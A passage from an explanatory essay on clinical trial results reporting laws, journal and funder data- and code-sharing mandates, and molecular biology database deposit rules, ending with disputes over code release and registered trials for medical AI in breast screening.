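Reporting then improved a great deal, and by late 2022 sponsors had posted results for about 84% of due trials. Large non-commercial sponsors still lagged, with 55% reported in May 2021, but rates varied widely by country. British sponsors had reported 94%, Belgian sponsors 69% and German sponsors 58%, while sponsors in Spain, France and the Netherlands had the lowest rates. The British rate shows that universities can report nearly all their tr
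ial results.

### The law of 2022, and two very different counts

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022, turned the guideline into a legal duty. Sponsors of drug trials beyond Phase 1 must post a scientific summary and a summary for lay readers on a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). They have 12 months from the end of the trial, or six if it involved children, unless they get an extension beforehand.

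The first study of compliance appeared in 2026. Bruckner, its lead author and the founder of TranspariMED, reports on the group's website that of the first 234 trials due to report results, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late and 98 had not made substantive results public (*Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*). A letter from 20 health groups, coordinated by Health Action International (2026), breaks the 98 down further.

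| What the sponsor had posted | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full results, on time | 116 | 49.6% |
| Full results, late | 20 | 8.5% |
| Full scientific results but no lay summary | 4 | 1.7% |
| A results document without participant numbers, main outcome data or both | 47 | 20.1% |
| No scientific results document | 47 | 20.1% |

"Without substantive results" is slightly too harsh, because four of the 98 lacked only the lay summary. Some documents in the fourth row stated that nobody had analysed the results, and others left it unclear whether any patients had enrolled. Bruckner concluded that sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never looked inside the files. The trials are an early and possibly unusual sample. CTIS held more than 8,400 trials of this kind, and the first whose results fell due had to end within about three years of CTIS opening.

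On 15 June 2026, the health groups sent their letter to the management board of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs CTIS. They asked for reminders to sponsors, public data on compliance, a clear procedure for extensions, and quality checks on the uploaded documents. The board's chair replied on 2 July in EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). He listed direct email reminders, better guidance, tools to track late results in each country, and quarterly figures by the end of the year. He called the quality of the content a shared responsibility of the agency, the Commission and the member states, but none of the measures he listed would check it.

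Bruckner (2026) wrote in November, in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, that fewer than 10% of trials with results due were missing them, according to the agency's latest data. He credited the agency with choosing a measure that would expose it if compliance fell.

The figures of 42% and under 10%, though only months apart, measure different things, so they do not show how much reporting improved. Much of the gap comes from whether anyone reads the uploads. The regulators do not appear to, so they presumably count a PDF without outcome data as a result. Counted that way, only the 47 trials in the bottom row of the table would have been missing scientific results, and the study's figure would fall from 42% to 20%.

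The rest of the gap, from 20% to under 10%, has at least two possible explanations. First, the agency's count is more recent, so it includes sponsors who reported late, perhaps after a reminder, and newly due trials whose sponsors may have been better prepared. Second, outsiders who cannot see that a trial has a deadline extension will count it as missing, even though it is not overdue. Bruckner suggests this may be why a Polish team's dashboard gives a different compliance rate from the agency's. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed, so the improvement since the study may be large or fairly small.

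Checking the content of uploads would partly solve this problem. The agency plans to make sponsors enter results as structured numbers but has not announced a date. A form that required the number of participants would stop the emptiest uploads.

### New duties in Britain and France

The United Kingdom made reporting trial results a legal duty for the first time on 28 April 2026, according to *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026), from the Health Research Authority (HRA). Sponsors of medicine trials must register them before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner. They must publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end and offer participants a version they can understand. Failing to register or publish is an offence, and the medicines regulator can act if the sponsor does not correct the failure. The HRA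 allows deferrals that sponsors can justify and, rarely, waivers for national security. Trials whose sponsors applied before 28 April may be exempt from some of the requirements. It is too early to judge how well the duty to publish results works, because a trial that ended on the day the law took effect would have until April 2027 to report.

France has instead made trial registration a condition of some research grants. In May 2025 a working group appointed by the French Ministry of Research (2025) called for the timely posting of all trial results. On 20 July 2026 the French Ministry of Health's *Note d’information n° DGRINES/RI1/2026/101* (2026) introduced the funding condition when it opened that year's competition for hospital and health-care research grants. To stay eligible for money already awarded, projects must be on ClinicalTrials.gov, CTIS or an equivalent registry, and investigators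 must keep the entry up to date. The registry must also keep a public history of changes, which would let readers spot edited outcomes like those Scott and colleagues found in psychiatry trials.

The ministry requires investigators to register their trials but only "expects" them to post the results. This is milder than the policy campaigners announced, which was a cut in funding for researchers who fail to register and report. However, the payment schedule in an annex appears to hold back the last 10% of a grant until the team has submitted a paper and posted the results in a registry. The condition applies only to the ministry's own grants, not to company trials or those with other funders.

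### What raised reporting rates

Governments and campaigners have tried to get more trial results published through public trackers, reminders, conditions on funding and the threat of fines. Most of the evidence comes from comparing reporting rates before and after a measure was introduced, or between countries, so it seldom shows which measure caused a change.

The case for trackers rests mainly on Europe, where the share of due trials with reported results rose from about half in 2018 to 84% in late 2022. The Oxford team launched its tracker on the day it published its study, letting anyone look up a university and see which results were overdue. The timing fits, but the tracker can't be the whole explanation, because it covered every country on the register, and British universities reached 94% while French ones stayed near the bottom. Some national factor must have made the difference,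 perhaps by giving the people named on the tracker a reason to care. The American tracker lists each overdue trial and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. TranspariMED's *French government report calls for new law* notes that most large American sponsors now report promptly despite the FDA's reluctance to enforce the law. Publicity may explain this, but sponsors may also simply have grown used to the law.

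The evidence for reminders is somewhat better, because each one goes to a particular sponsor about a particular trial. According to RAPS, the EMA listed overdue trials on the older register, national regulators in six countries contacted the sponsors, and reporting improved. The health groups, which had reason to be critical, also credited the agency and some national regulators with raising the older register's reporting rates. In the United States, UAEM found that the FDA's notices had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. Only eight of the 232 pre-notices led to a formal notice, as one would expect if most sponsors complied after the first letter, though the FDA may also have dropped some cases. Trackers and campaigners were already putting pressure on these sponsors, and some would have reported eventually without a letter.

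The best recent evidence for personal contact comes from France. Ouvrir la Science's *The 2025 French Open Science Monitor* tracks whether trials completed between 2012 and 2021 have results in a registry or journal. For academic sponsors, the share with results rose from 31% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. In that year the government published its report, the national press covered it, officials opened talks with each academic sponsor, and a new support unit began helping them post results. The share for a fixed group of old trials can only rise as late results appear, but for all sponsors together it rose by two points between 2022 and 2024 and then by five in the following year, so the acceleration is probably real. This is still a correlation, and because everything happened at once, nobody can tell whether the talks, the practical help or the bad press caused it.

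The funding condition can't have caused that rise, because the ministry introduced it a year later. In general, there is little evidence that funding conditions work. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, announced that researchers who failed to register or report trials would get no more grants. UAEM confirms that the NIH has the power to withhold money, but that is weak evidence that the condition improves reporting. A better argument is the analogy with the journal editors' rule, which brought thousands of trials into the registries because investigators needed the journals to publish their work. Academic investigators need grants at least as much, and they have the worst reporting record of any group.

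The American experience shows only that many trials go unreported when nobody expects to pay the fine. About 70% of the trials in the FDA's analysis had results, despite a possible penalty of $10,000 a day. Under the older European guideline, which had no formal enforcement, the figure reached 84%. The two groups of trials differ too much for a close comparison, but a high rate clearly doesn't require the threat of fines. That threat also can't explain why European companies had reported results for a much higher share of their trials than universities had in 2018, since neither faced a penalty under the guideline.

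Fines might work much better if regulators imposed them, and European countries now have the power to do so. When RAPS reported on the countries' maximum fines, most of those that had set one had chosen between €25,000 and €50,000, while Belgium had chosen up to €250,000. Until 2026, however, at least one national regulator could not identify the overdue trials it was responsible for, as it told TranspariMED. The EMA has since fixed that problem, and Bruckner's team plans to send each of the 30 national regulators a list of its unreported trials and ask when it will enforce the law.

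## Medical journals that require data and code

A registry's results summary gives totals and averages, such as how many patients in each group had a heart attack. To check how the investigators reached those numbers, an outsider needs the individual patient data (a table with a row for each participant) and the investigators' analysis code. The reporting laws don't require sponsors to publish either, so most of the pressure to release them has come from journals and funders.

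Journals have tried four policies, and people often describe all of them as requiring data sharing:

- Under encouragement, the journal asks authors to share their data but publishes the paper whether or not they do.
- Under a statement rule, authors must include a data availability statement, a sentence saying whether and how others can obtain the data. A statement that nobody can have them is acceptable.
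- Under an on-request rule, authors must promise to send the data to anyone who makes a reasonable request.
- Under a deposit rule, authors must put the data in a repository (an online archive) before the paper appears.

Only a rule that requires deposit lets an editor check compliance before publication, while the journal can still reject the paper. An author who breaks a promise to share on request does so after publication, when the editor has little leverage.

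Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, reviewed 105 studies that had looked for data or code behind 2.1 million medical articles. They estimated that 8% of papers published between 2016 and 2021 declared their data public but that 2% actually shared them. Declarations rose from 4% of papers in 2014 to 9% in 2020, but actual sharing did not rise significantly. For code, the declared and actual rates were both below 0.5%. The review also gives separate estimates by journal policy.

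| Journal's policy | Papers declaring public data | Data actually obtained | 95% confidence interval for data obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 17% | 4% | 0–95% |
| Sharing encouraged | 17% | 8% | 0–48% |
| Data on request | – | 21% | 4–47% |
| Public sharing mandatory | 65% | 33% | 5–69% |

Stricter policies are associated with more sharing, but each estimate of how often data were obtained comes from only two or three studies, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The studies also covered different journals, and Hamilton and colleagues had too little data to compare the policies directly. Among journals with a mandate, compliance ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 40%. Studies that examine a single policy closely are more informative.

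### Statements instead of data

In 2016 the ICMJE proposed requiring data sharing, as it already required trial registration. Authors would have had to make anonymised patient data public within six months of publication. After a debate, the committee adopted a weaker rule in June 2017, as Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) recount in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*. Since July 2018 authors have had to state whether they will share their data, but they are free to say no.

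*Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials that *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *NEJM* published in the first 21 months of the rule. In 334 of them (69%), the authors declared they would share data. By April 2020, only two of the 334 articles had patient data publicly available on a journal website, and both came from the same trial.

In most of the other 332 articles, the authors had offered something narrower than public data, so it would be wrong to count all 332 as broken promises. In 143 they told readers to ask them for the data, and in 78 to ask the company. Danchev and colleagues did not test those offers, but they did check the 89 articles that promised data through a repository, and found the data there for 17. Of the 72 with missing data, 37 had made access conditional on an embargo or on approval of the product, so some of those data may have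 arrived later. The other 35 had set no such condition.

Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, requested data from 65 trials published before the ICMJE's rule and 65 published after it, all in ten leading surgical journals. They obtained usable data for two trials in each group. None of the earlier papers had a data availability statement, while 11 of the later ones did. Six of those statements said that the data were unavailable. The other five offered data on request, but the team followed their instructions and received no reply.

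The study barely tested the ICMJE's policy as written, because only one of the ten journals had adopted rules that met it. The team also designed it to detect a rise from under 5% of trials to over 25%, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Weak implementation is common elsewhere too. *Data sharing statements for clinical trials* (2025) found that 24 of the 78 cardiology journals that asked authors for a statement published none in their trial reports.

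Authors who intend to share their data usually keep control of it. *Researcher Adherence to Journal Data Sharing Policies*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, examined research published in 2022 in 134 leading medical journals, of which 36 required data sharing and 98 recommended it. Authors said they intended to share data in 55% of the interventional studies and 44% of the observational ones. Most of those who intended to share would release only the data behind the published results, and only to researchers and for purposes that the lead investigator approved.

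### Promises to share on request

*The BMJ* adopted a stricter rule than the ICMJE, and did so earlier. From January 2013 it published drug and device trials only if the authors agreed to supply patient data on reasonable request, and in 2015 it extended the rule to all trials. The editorial announcing the extension, *The BMJ requires data sharing on request for all trials*, reported that every author had agreed and that the journal had rejected no papers for non-compliance. At that stage, though, authors only had to promise to share their data.

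*Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2016) reports an early test of data sharing. The researchers sampled *BMJ* research articles from 2009 to 2015, emailed requests for data to 38 that offered it, and received data from six. Many of these papers predated the rule or were not trials, so the result is better evidence of authors' habits than of compliance.

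Naudet and colleagues tested whether requiring data sharing works. They requested data from 37 randomised trials submitted to *The BMJ* or *PLOS Medicine* after those journals had made sharing a condition of publication. They followed the instructions in each paper and sent up to three reminders to authors who did not answer. They had preregistered a plan to call the policies effective if more than 80% of the trials shared data. They received data for 19 trials and could use the data for 17 (46% of the 37).

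Authors who shared their data took a median of four days, though one took 191. Naudet and colleagues received no data for 18 trials. For nine of these, the authors never replied or stopped replying after agreeing to help. Six teams refused. One team, responsible for two of the trials, asked for £607 to cover its costs, which Naudet and colleagues declined to pay because others had shared for free. Negotiations over the last trial were unfinished after seven months.

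The team then repeated the main analysis of each of the 17 trials. Fourteen reproduced fully. Two had errors that left the conclusions unchanged. One of these two had counted repeated events in the same patient as if they came from different people. The last paper did not describe its methods well enough for anyone to repeat them.

That record is reassuring, but it covers only authors who were willing to be checked, and they may have been the most confident in their results. The team also worked from cleaned data, so it would have missed any mistakes or bias in how the investigators had classified each patient's symptoms and side effects. Naudet and colleagues cite Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in depressed adolescents. Its original paper presented the drug as safe and effective, but researchers who re-examined the forms filled in for each patient found that it did not work and had serious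 safety problems.

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) is the largest test of whether researchers keep their promises to share data. It covered every article published in January 2019 by 333 open-access BioMed Central journals, which required a data sharing statement. The most common statement, in 42% of articles, offered the data on reasonable request. The team requested data for 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 254 authors replied, and 122 (6.8%) provided the data.

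Some authors may not have thought a survey of compliance was a reasonable request, and might have been more responsive to a researcher with a medical question. Even so, almost half of those who replied sent data, so the main problem was that authors did not reply. Bergeat and colleagues found that some email addresses in papers no longer worked. A deposit rule avoids this problem because nobody has to find the author years later.

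### The BMJ's deposit rule

Loder, Macdonald and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ*, admitted that not all authors had honoured their promises to share data. For trials submitted from 1 May 2024, the journal requires authors to place the relevant data in a lasting, publicly accessible repository before publication and to link to them in the paper. It also requires the analysis code for all research, not only trials, and publishes it beside the paper.

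The main exception to the deposit rule is data from observational studies and other research that isn't a trial, which the rule does not yet cover. These studies often use records from registries that belong to someone else, and the researchers may have no right to share them. The journal intends to extend the rule but has found no general solution to the problems of permission and privacy. Code raises fewer of these problems, so the editors could require it from everyone.

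The first evaluation suggests that the rule made a large difference. *Availability of individual patient data*, a preprint from May 2026, compared trials that the journal published in 2023, before the change, with trials submitted under the new rule and published in 2025. None of the 32 earlier trials had openly available patient data, compared with 19 of the 33 later ones (58%). In five other medical journals with weaker requirements, the share in 2025 ranged from 0% to 5.6%, so a general shift among medical researchers can't explain the rise.

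Authors who dislike sharing may now submit their trials elsewhere, which would raise the sharing rate without changing anyone's behaviour. However, the journal published about as many trials as before. Although the journal makes depositing data a condition of publication, 14 of the 33 trials still had no openly available data. Seven repository links led to no data, which an editor could have found by opening them.

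### Mandatory code

The evidence on code also favours mandates over encouragement. Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, examined 453 articles from eight journals in genetics and computational biology. About half shared their analysis code, far more than in medicine generally. The odds that an article shared code were 2.3 times as high in the five journals that required it as in the three that only encouraged it. They found no significant difference for data sharing, but only two of the eight journals lacked a data mandate.

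The comparison depends heavily on two journals. Code was available for 88% of articles in *Bioinformatics*, which requires it, compared with 19% in *Nucleic Acids Research*, which encourages it. Most of the other journals were close to half, whatever their policy. Researchers who write for *Bioinformatics* are often developing software and would probably share more code anyway. Sharma and colleagues also cite a case where code sharing rose from 53% of papers in 2019 to 87% in 2022, around the time a mandate was introduced. The rate rose every year, so some of the increase may be part of a wider trend.

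More journals are adopting the stricter rule. *Formalizing our commitment to code sharing* (Pariente and Cadwallader, 2026) made code sharing mandatory at *PLOS Biology*, which already routinely asked authors for their code. *PLOS Medicine* followed in May 2026 with *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research*. Its staff check papers before acceptance and ask authors at that stage to make their code public. Authors who use a site such as GitHub must also put a copy in a permanent archive. Unlike the policies of some economics and political science journals, this one doesn't commit the journal to running the code.

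### Ecology journals as an outside check

Ecological research seldom involves patients, so ecology journals show what mandates can do when privacy is a smaller obstacle. Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice*, found that 38% of 275 journals in ecology and evolution required data and 27% required code. They also obtained submission records from two journals.

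In 2021 *Ecology Letters* asked only for a data availability statement, and two-thirds of submissions complied. But the paper's test statistics imply that only 34 of 201 submissions (17%) included a link to data. In late 2023, when the journal required a working link to data and code and its managing editors enforced the rule, 124 of 291 submissions (43%) included one. Compliance fell because the policy asked for more, but the share of submissions with a link more than doubled. These figures are for first submissions, before the editors had followed up with authors, and nobody checked what the links led to.

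*Proceedings of the Royal Society B* has required data and code since about 2017 and returns manuscripts submitted without them. Of 2,000 research submissions with associated data, 96.5% appeared to provide a link or a supplementary file. This figure excludes manuscripts that editors returned and authors never resubmitted, so it measures compliance among manuscripts that passed the check, not how often authors comply unprompted. The policy also covers code, but the submission form had questions only about data, and only about a third of the submissions mentioned code.

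Funders can enforce a rule in the same way. In February 2020, the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) began suspending funding for trials that broke its registration policy. It reports that 98% of its trials have fully complied since then, compared with 56% of those funded in the previous three years. This is better evidence that funding conditions work than the record of the NIH or the French ministry, although it concerns registration rather than data. Researchers outside the trial team can now get data from 53% of MRC trials.

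### Privacy, cost and fear of critics

The most serious objection to public data is that it could reveal patients' identities. Removing names is not enough, since a birth date and a postcode can together identify someone. Three of the 19 datasets that Naudet and colleagues received still contained birth dates, and one of those also gave the patient's country and postcode. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict what researchers may do with medical records. Hamilton and colleagues found that researchers who studied human participants were 56% less likely to make data public than those who did not.

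Privacy nevertheless explains less of the withholding than one might expect. None of the authors who failed to share data with Naudet and colleagues mentioned privacy. Of the 153 articles in Danchev and colleagues' sample that did not offer data, 15 cited privacy and 83 gave no reason. Systematic reviews mostly combine published results and seldom involve patient records, yet most of those in one study did not share their data. An earlier version of the Hamilton meta-analysis, *Rates and predictors of data and code sharing*, cites this study, in which 28% of reviews shared their data under a mandate, 1% under encouragement and none where the journal had no policy.

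Consent is a stronger objection to sharing data. Five of the 11 surgical teams that refused to share data with Bergeat and colleagues said they had no ethics approval to do so. If patients agreed to take part on the understanding that only the investigators would see their records, a journal can't change that agreement afterwards. Investigators starting a trial now can ask for permission to share, so this objection should weaken as journals publish fewer older trials.

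The second objection is cost. Somebody has to label the variables, remove identifying details and sometimes translate the database. In *Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers’ practices and perceived barriers*, a survey of one field, 26% of respondents said they did not know how to prepare their data. But £607 is small compared with the cost of running a trial, and a team that plans to share from the start will have less work to do at the end. Naudet and colleagues suggest that funders let investigators spend grant money on this preparation, which seems fairer than charging whoever asks for the data.

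Researchers also fear that competitors will use their data to publish first. Trials take years, and the team may have planned several papers from one dataset. The usual solution is an embargo, a period in which only the original team may use the data. In Danchev and colleagues' sample, 158 of the 334 articles that offered data had an embargo, and about half of these embargoes lasted a year or less. Embargoes address the researchers' fear, but doctors may start acting on a trial's results before anyone outside the team can check them.

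Some researchers also fear hostile reanalysis. In the survey of complementary medicine researchers, 37% worried about unintended uses of their data and 32% about misinterpretation, compared with 29% who worried about patients' privacy. One investigator told Naudet and colleagues of the risk of "naming and shaming", and some authors were more willing to share data for a meta-analysis than for a check on their own paper. This fear has some basis, because a critic with the full dataset can try one analysis after another until the result disappears. Critics should therefore register a plan first, as Naudet and colleagues did. But discomfort at being checked is not a good reason to withhold data, since checking is a large part of the policy's purpose.

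### Controlled access

Controlled-access repositories are a compromise between publishing data openly and not sharing it. Investigators deposit the patient data, and outsiders apply to the repository for access, explain their purpose and agree to conditions, such as not trying to identify anyone. The main general-purpose repositories are ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), which drug companies started, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, and Vivli. US government institutes run others for particular diseases.

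*Data sharing*, BMJ's author guidance, asks for controlled-access repositories when the data concern individual patients, and Loder and colleagues give Vivli as an example of a repository that meets the 2024 rule. Data can therefore count as "publicly accessible" if anyone may apply for them, even if not everyone may download them.

Investigators have used these repositories unevenly. Of the 89 articles in Danchev and colleagues' sample that promised a repository, 31 named CSDR, seven YODA, seven Vivli, and 30 one supported by the NIH. The data were in the repository for 7 of the 22 trials funded only by the NIH and 7 of the 46 funded only by industry, a difference that could be due to chance. Danchev and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 966 registered trials from four large drug companies. CSDR listed 53% of them and offered every document, including the raw data, for 40%. The heart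 institute whose trials Kaplan and Irvin studied had only 100 studies in its repository by May 2016.

Controlled access protects patients better than a public download, and it leaves a record of who requested which data. Its usefulness for checking results depends on who approves the requests. Of the 114 industry-funded trials that declared data sharing, 72 directed requests to the company, which could then choose who checked its results. An independent repository removes that conflict of interest, provided that the data have actually been deposited there.

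## Gene and protein databases, and AI papers published without code

Molecular biologists adopted compulsory data deposit decades before *The BMJ* did. An author who has worked out a gene's sequence or a protein's shape sends it to a public database, which issues a unique accession number. The author prints the number in the paper, and an editor can look it up to check whether the data are there.

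### Accession numbers and the Bermuda Principles

Researchers deposit DNA sequences in GenBank in the United States or in its partner databases in Europe and Japan, and the three exchange entries daily. In the late 1980s journal editors began encouraging authors to deposit sequences there, partly because raw sequences took up too many pages and were of little use without a computer. By 1992 at least 36 journals had made deposit a condition of publication, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project. *Nature* had not, because its editor, John Maddox, thought such a requirement lay outside a journal's jurisdiction. Some sequences reported in papers took a year or more to become public.

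The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, went much further than the journals. Its American funders at first gave laboratories six months to release their data. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, biologists who had worked on the DNA of a nematode worm, proposed that laboratories release new sequence every day, before anyone had written a paper about it.

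The resulting Bermuda Principles, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, are slightly looser. Large sequencing centres were to release their data as soon as possible, and some would automatically release all stretches longer than 1,000 bases (the letters of DNA) daily. The large centres were to submit finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

Daily release helped laboratories avoid duplicating work and catch errors early. It also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet knew, because a sequence that is already public is no longer new. The meeting's report recorded unanimous support for daily release, but Maynard Olson, who had mapped the DNA of yeast and had boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had been in favour. He objected that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running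 properly. This worry was reasonable, and the scientists dealt with it by labelling unfinished sequence as unreliable and keeping it apart from finished sequence.

The principles had no legal force, so compliance depended largely on the two funders that paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. Even so, technical problems in 1997 limited some centres to releasing data once a quarter. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few laboratories managed daily release, but that sharing before publication became established.

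Germany's research ministry had a conflicting policy that let its scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies privileged access for three months. In March 1997 senior American officials warned the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not taking part in the project. By the 1998 meeting, the ministry had lifted the restrictions for its sequencing laboratories.

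The laboratories also gave one another a reason to release data. Each could reserve regions of the genome to sequence, and in 1997 they agreed that none could reserve more than about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year. A laboratory that withheld data could therefore reserve less of the genome.

Ordinary authors faced less pressure, and some did not follow the journals' rules. In *How Much Doesn't Get Submitted to GenBank?*, Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter (2006) checked recent papers in six journals that required deposit. Depending on the journal, 3% to 20% of papers gave no accession number, and the sequences from 3% to 15% of studies had not been deposited at all. Noor and colleagues mostly blamed forgetfulness and weak checking. Reviewers did not see enforcing the rule as their job, and office staff often could not tell which papers needed a number. Noor and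 colleagues suggested giving authors a month's notice and then removing the paper from the journal's website until the data appeared.

### The campaign for the Protein Data Bank

Crystallographers usually find the shape of a protein by firing X-rays at a crystal of it and measuring how the X-rays scatter. They then build a model, a list of atomic positions that fits the measurements. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) has collected these models since 1971. At first it relied on volunteers, and its head wrote to crystallographers to tell them it existed.

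In the 1980s some crystallographers began to campaign for a rule that researchers must deposit their structural models. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 scientists signed (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020, *The data universe of structural biology*). In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines recommending deposition, and over the following years nearly all the relevant journals made it compulsory. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 71 new X-ray structures in 1989 and 1,067 in 1994, although faster methods probably explain part of the increase.

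The 1989 guidelines had two large gaps. Authors could publish a paper and keep the model hidden for a time, and they did not have to deposit the measurements behind the model. Journals closed the first gap in 1998 by requiring release on publication. In 1997, depositors had asked the archive to withhold more than 75% of new entries for a year. *Protein Data Bank Deposits* (Sussman, 1998) reports that after the change they asked for a delay on fewer than 22% of the entries made with the archive's latest software. Few of the policies in medicine produced such a quick change.

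The second gap lasted until 2008, when depositing the measurements became mandatory. Until then the archive could check whether a model was chemically plausible, but not whether it fitted the experiment. The new requirement, and suspicions that some structures were fraudulent, led the archive to convene experts to design better tests. The archive now produces a validation report for each structure, showing how well the model fits the measurements and how it ranks against the rest of the archive. Many journals require authors to submit this report with the manuscript.

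*Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2011–2013, 99.8% of the crystal structures in new PDB entries came with both the model and the measurements. It also reports that for 3.4% of papers from 2012, authors had deposited the structure only after acceptance. Both figures leave out structures that were published but never deposited, so they don't measure compliance in the way that Noor and colleagues did for DNA.

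The timing of deposits suggests that editors did enforce the rule. Of the structures deposited between submission and acceptance, a quarter arrived in the last six days, and Joosten and colleagues think journals were probably holding papers back until the data were deposited. That was too late for reviewers to use a validation report. Among the papers *Nature* published from 2000 to 2012, 69% had structures deposited after submission. At *Proteins*, which told authors in one sentence to deposit everything when they submitted, 5% did.

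### Why depositing data became routine

Any deposit rule lets editors check compliance before they accept a paper. The accession number makes that check quick enough to be routine.

A standard format also makes it possible to check the contents. From the 1970s every PDB file followed the same layout, based on the 80 columns of a punched card, and hundreds of programs came to depend on it. The layout could not hold very large structures, and a replacement was published in 1997, but crystallographers were so attached to the old format that the new one became the archive's main format only in 2011. Because the files are uniform, a computer can run the same tests on every new structure. Nobody could do this with the clinical trial datasets that Naudet and colleagues collected, because each research team had organised its data in its own way.

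Authors also did not have to build or maintain the databases themselves. The NIH has housed GenBank since 1992, and an American national laboratory ran the PDB until a consortium of research institutions took over in 1999. Partners in Europe and Japan later joined the consortium in running a single worldwide archive, so authors deposit structures in the same place where readers look for them.

Depositors benefit from the archive too. Crystallographers often use an existing structure as the starting point for solving a new one. Users downloaded PDB files 900 million times in 2019. By contrast, heart specialists seldom need a rival's patient records to finish a trial. Crystallographers worry that an early deposit will alert competitors, but the archive can keep an entry private until the paper appears. Depositors can also hide the protein's sequence until then, as they had for about two-thirds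 of the entries awaiting release in 2013.

Archives and accession numbers are not enough if journals don't check. Studies of microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the human gut, also produce DNA sequences that belong in public databases. *Tier-based standards for FAIR sequence data and metadata sharing in microbiome research* used an automated method to assess 2,929 human gut papers published between 2003 and 2023, and found that 45.2% did not meet minimum standards for open sequence data. *Every fifth published metagenome is not available to science* examined papers from 2016 to 2019 and found that the journal's discipline best predicted whether the data were accessible. This suggests that authors follow their field's habits as much as the written rule.

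Patient privacy is a smaller problem for these databases than in medicine, since a protein's structure identifies nobody. Machine learning falls somewhere in between, because a program contains no patient records but the data used to train it may. The finished model may also be worth a lot of money to its owner. Privacy and commercial value both came up in a dispute over breast screening.

### Google's breast-screening model

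In January 2020 *Nature* published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, by McKinney and colleagues, mostly from Google. They tested a model on past mammograms from Britain and the United States and reported that it missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read the scans. They did not release the code, which they said relied too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They described their methods in a supplement, which they wrote was detailed enough to "support replication with non-proprietary libraries".

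Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the University of Toronto and more than 20 colleagues disputed this in *Nature* that October, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that a written description can conceal how complex a program is, and that small details of the code can have large effects on training and evaluation. Haibe-Kains told a reporter that the study they were criticising was "a very exciting study that has nothing to do with science". He added that he was objecting to a trend and not to this one study.

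McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and published more details of how they had trained the model, but still declined to release it. They argued that such software is a medical device, which people could misuse if it circulated without regulatory oversight. They also wrote that developing medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable, and suggested a parallel with drugs.

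The risk of misuse is a fair reason to restrict the trained model but a poor one to withhold the training code, which cannot be used for diagnosis until somebody trains a model with it. Haibe-Kains went too far in saying that the study had nothing to do with science, since the supplement described the methods and nobody had shown the results to be wrong, though outsiders could not easily check them.

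Releasing the code would have solved only part of the problem, because anyone checking the results also needs mammograms. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) calls the most popular public collections outdated and small. It packages five open models so that other researchers can run them all on their own images and compare the results. A hospital can then test a model without sending its patients' images to anyone, but only if the model's developers are willing to share it.

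### Medical AI in registered trials

A medical AI system can also be checked the way drugs are, by testing it on patients in a registered trial. The journal editors' registration rule covers any study that assigns people to a treatment or procedure to measure its effect on their health, with no exception for software. Google's 2020 study used old mammograms and did not assign anyone to a treatment or procedure, so the rule did not apply.

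It did apply to a Swedish trial of Transpara, a different, commercial system. The investigators registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, Transpara first scored the images for risk, and usually only one radiologist read those with lower scores.

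The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. This is a harder test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of those grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the investigators had set out only to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and they did. Radiologists using AI also found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

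Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Without a registered main outcome, the team could have declared success then and treated interval cancers as secondary.

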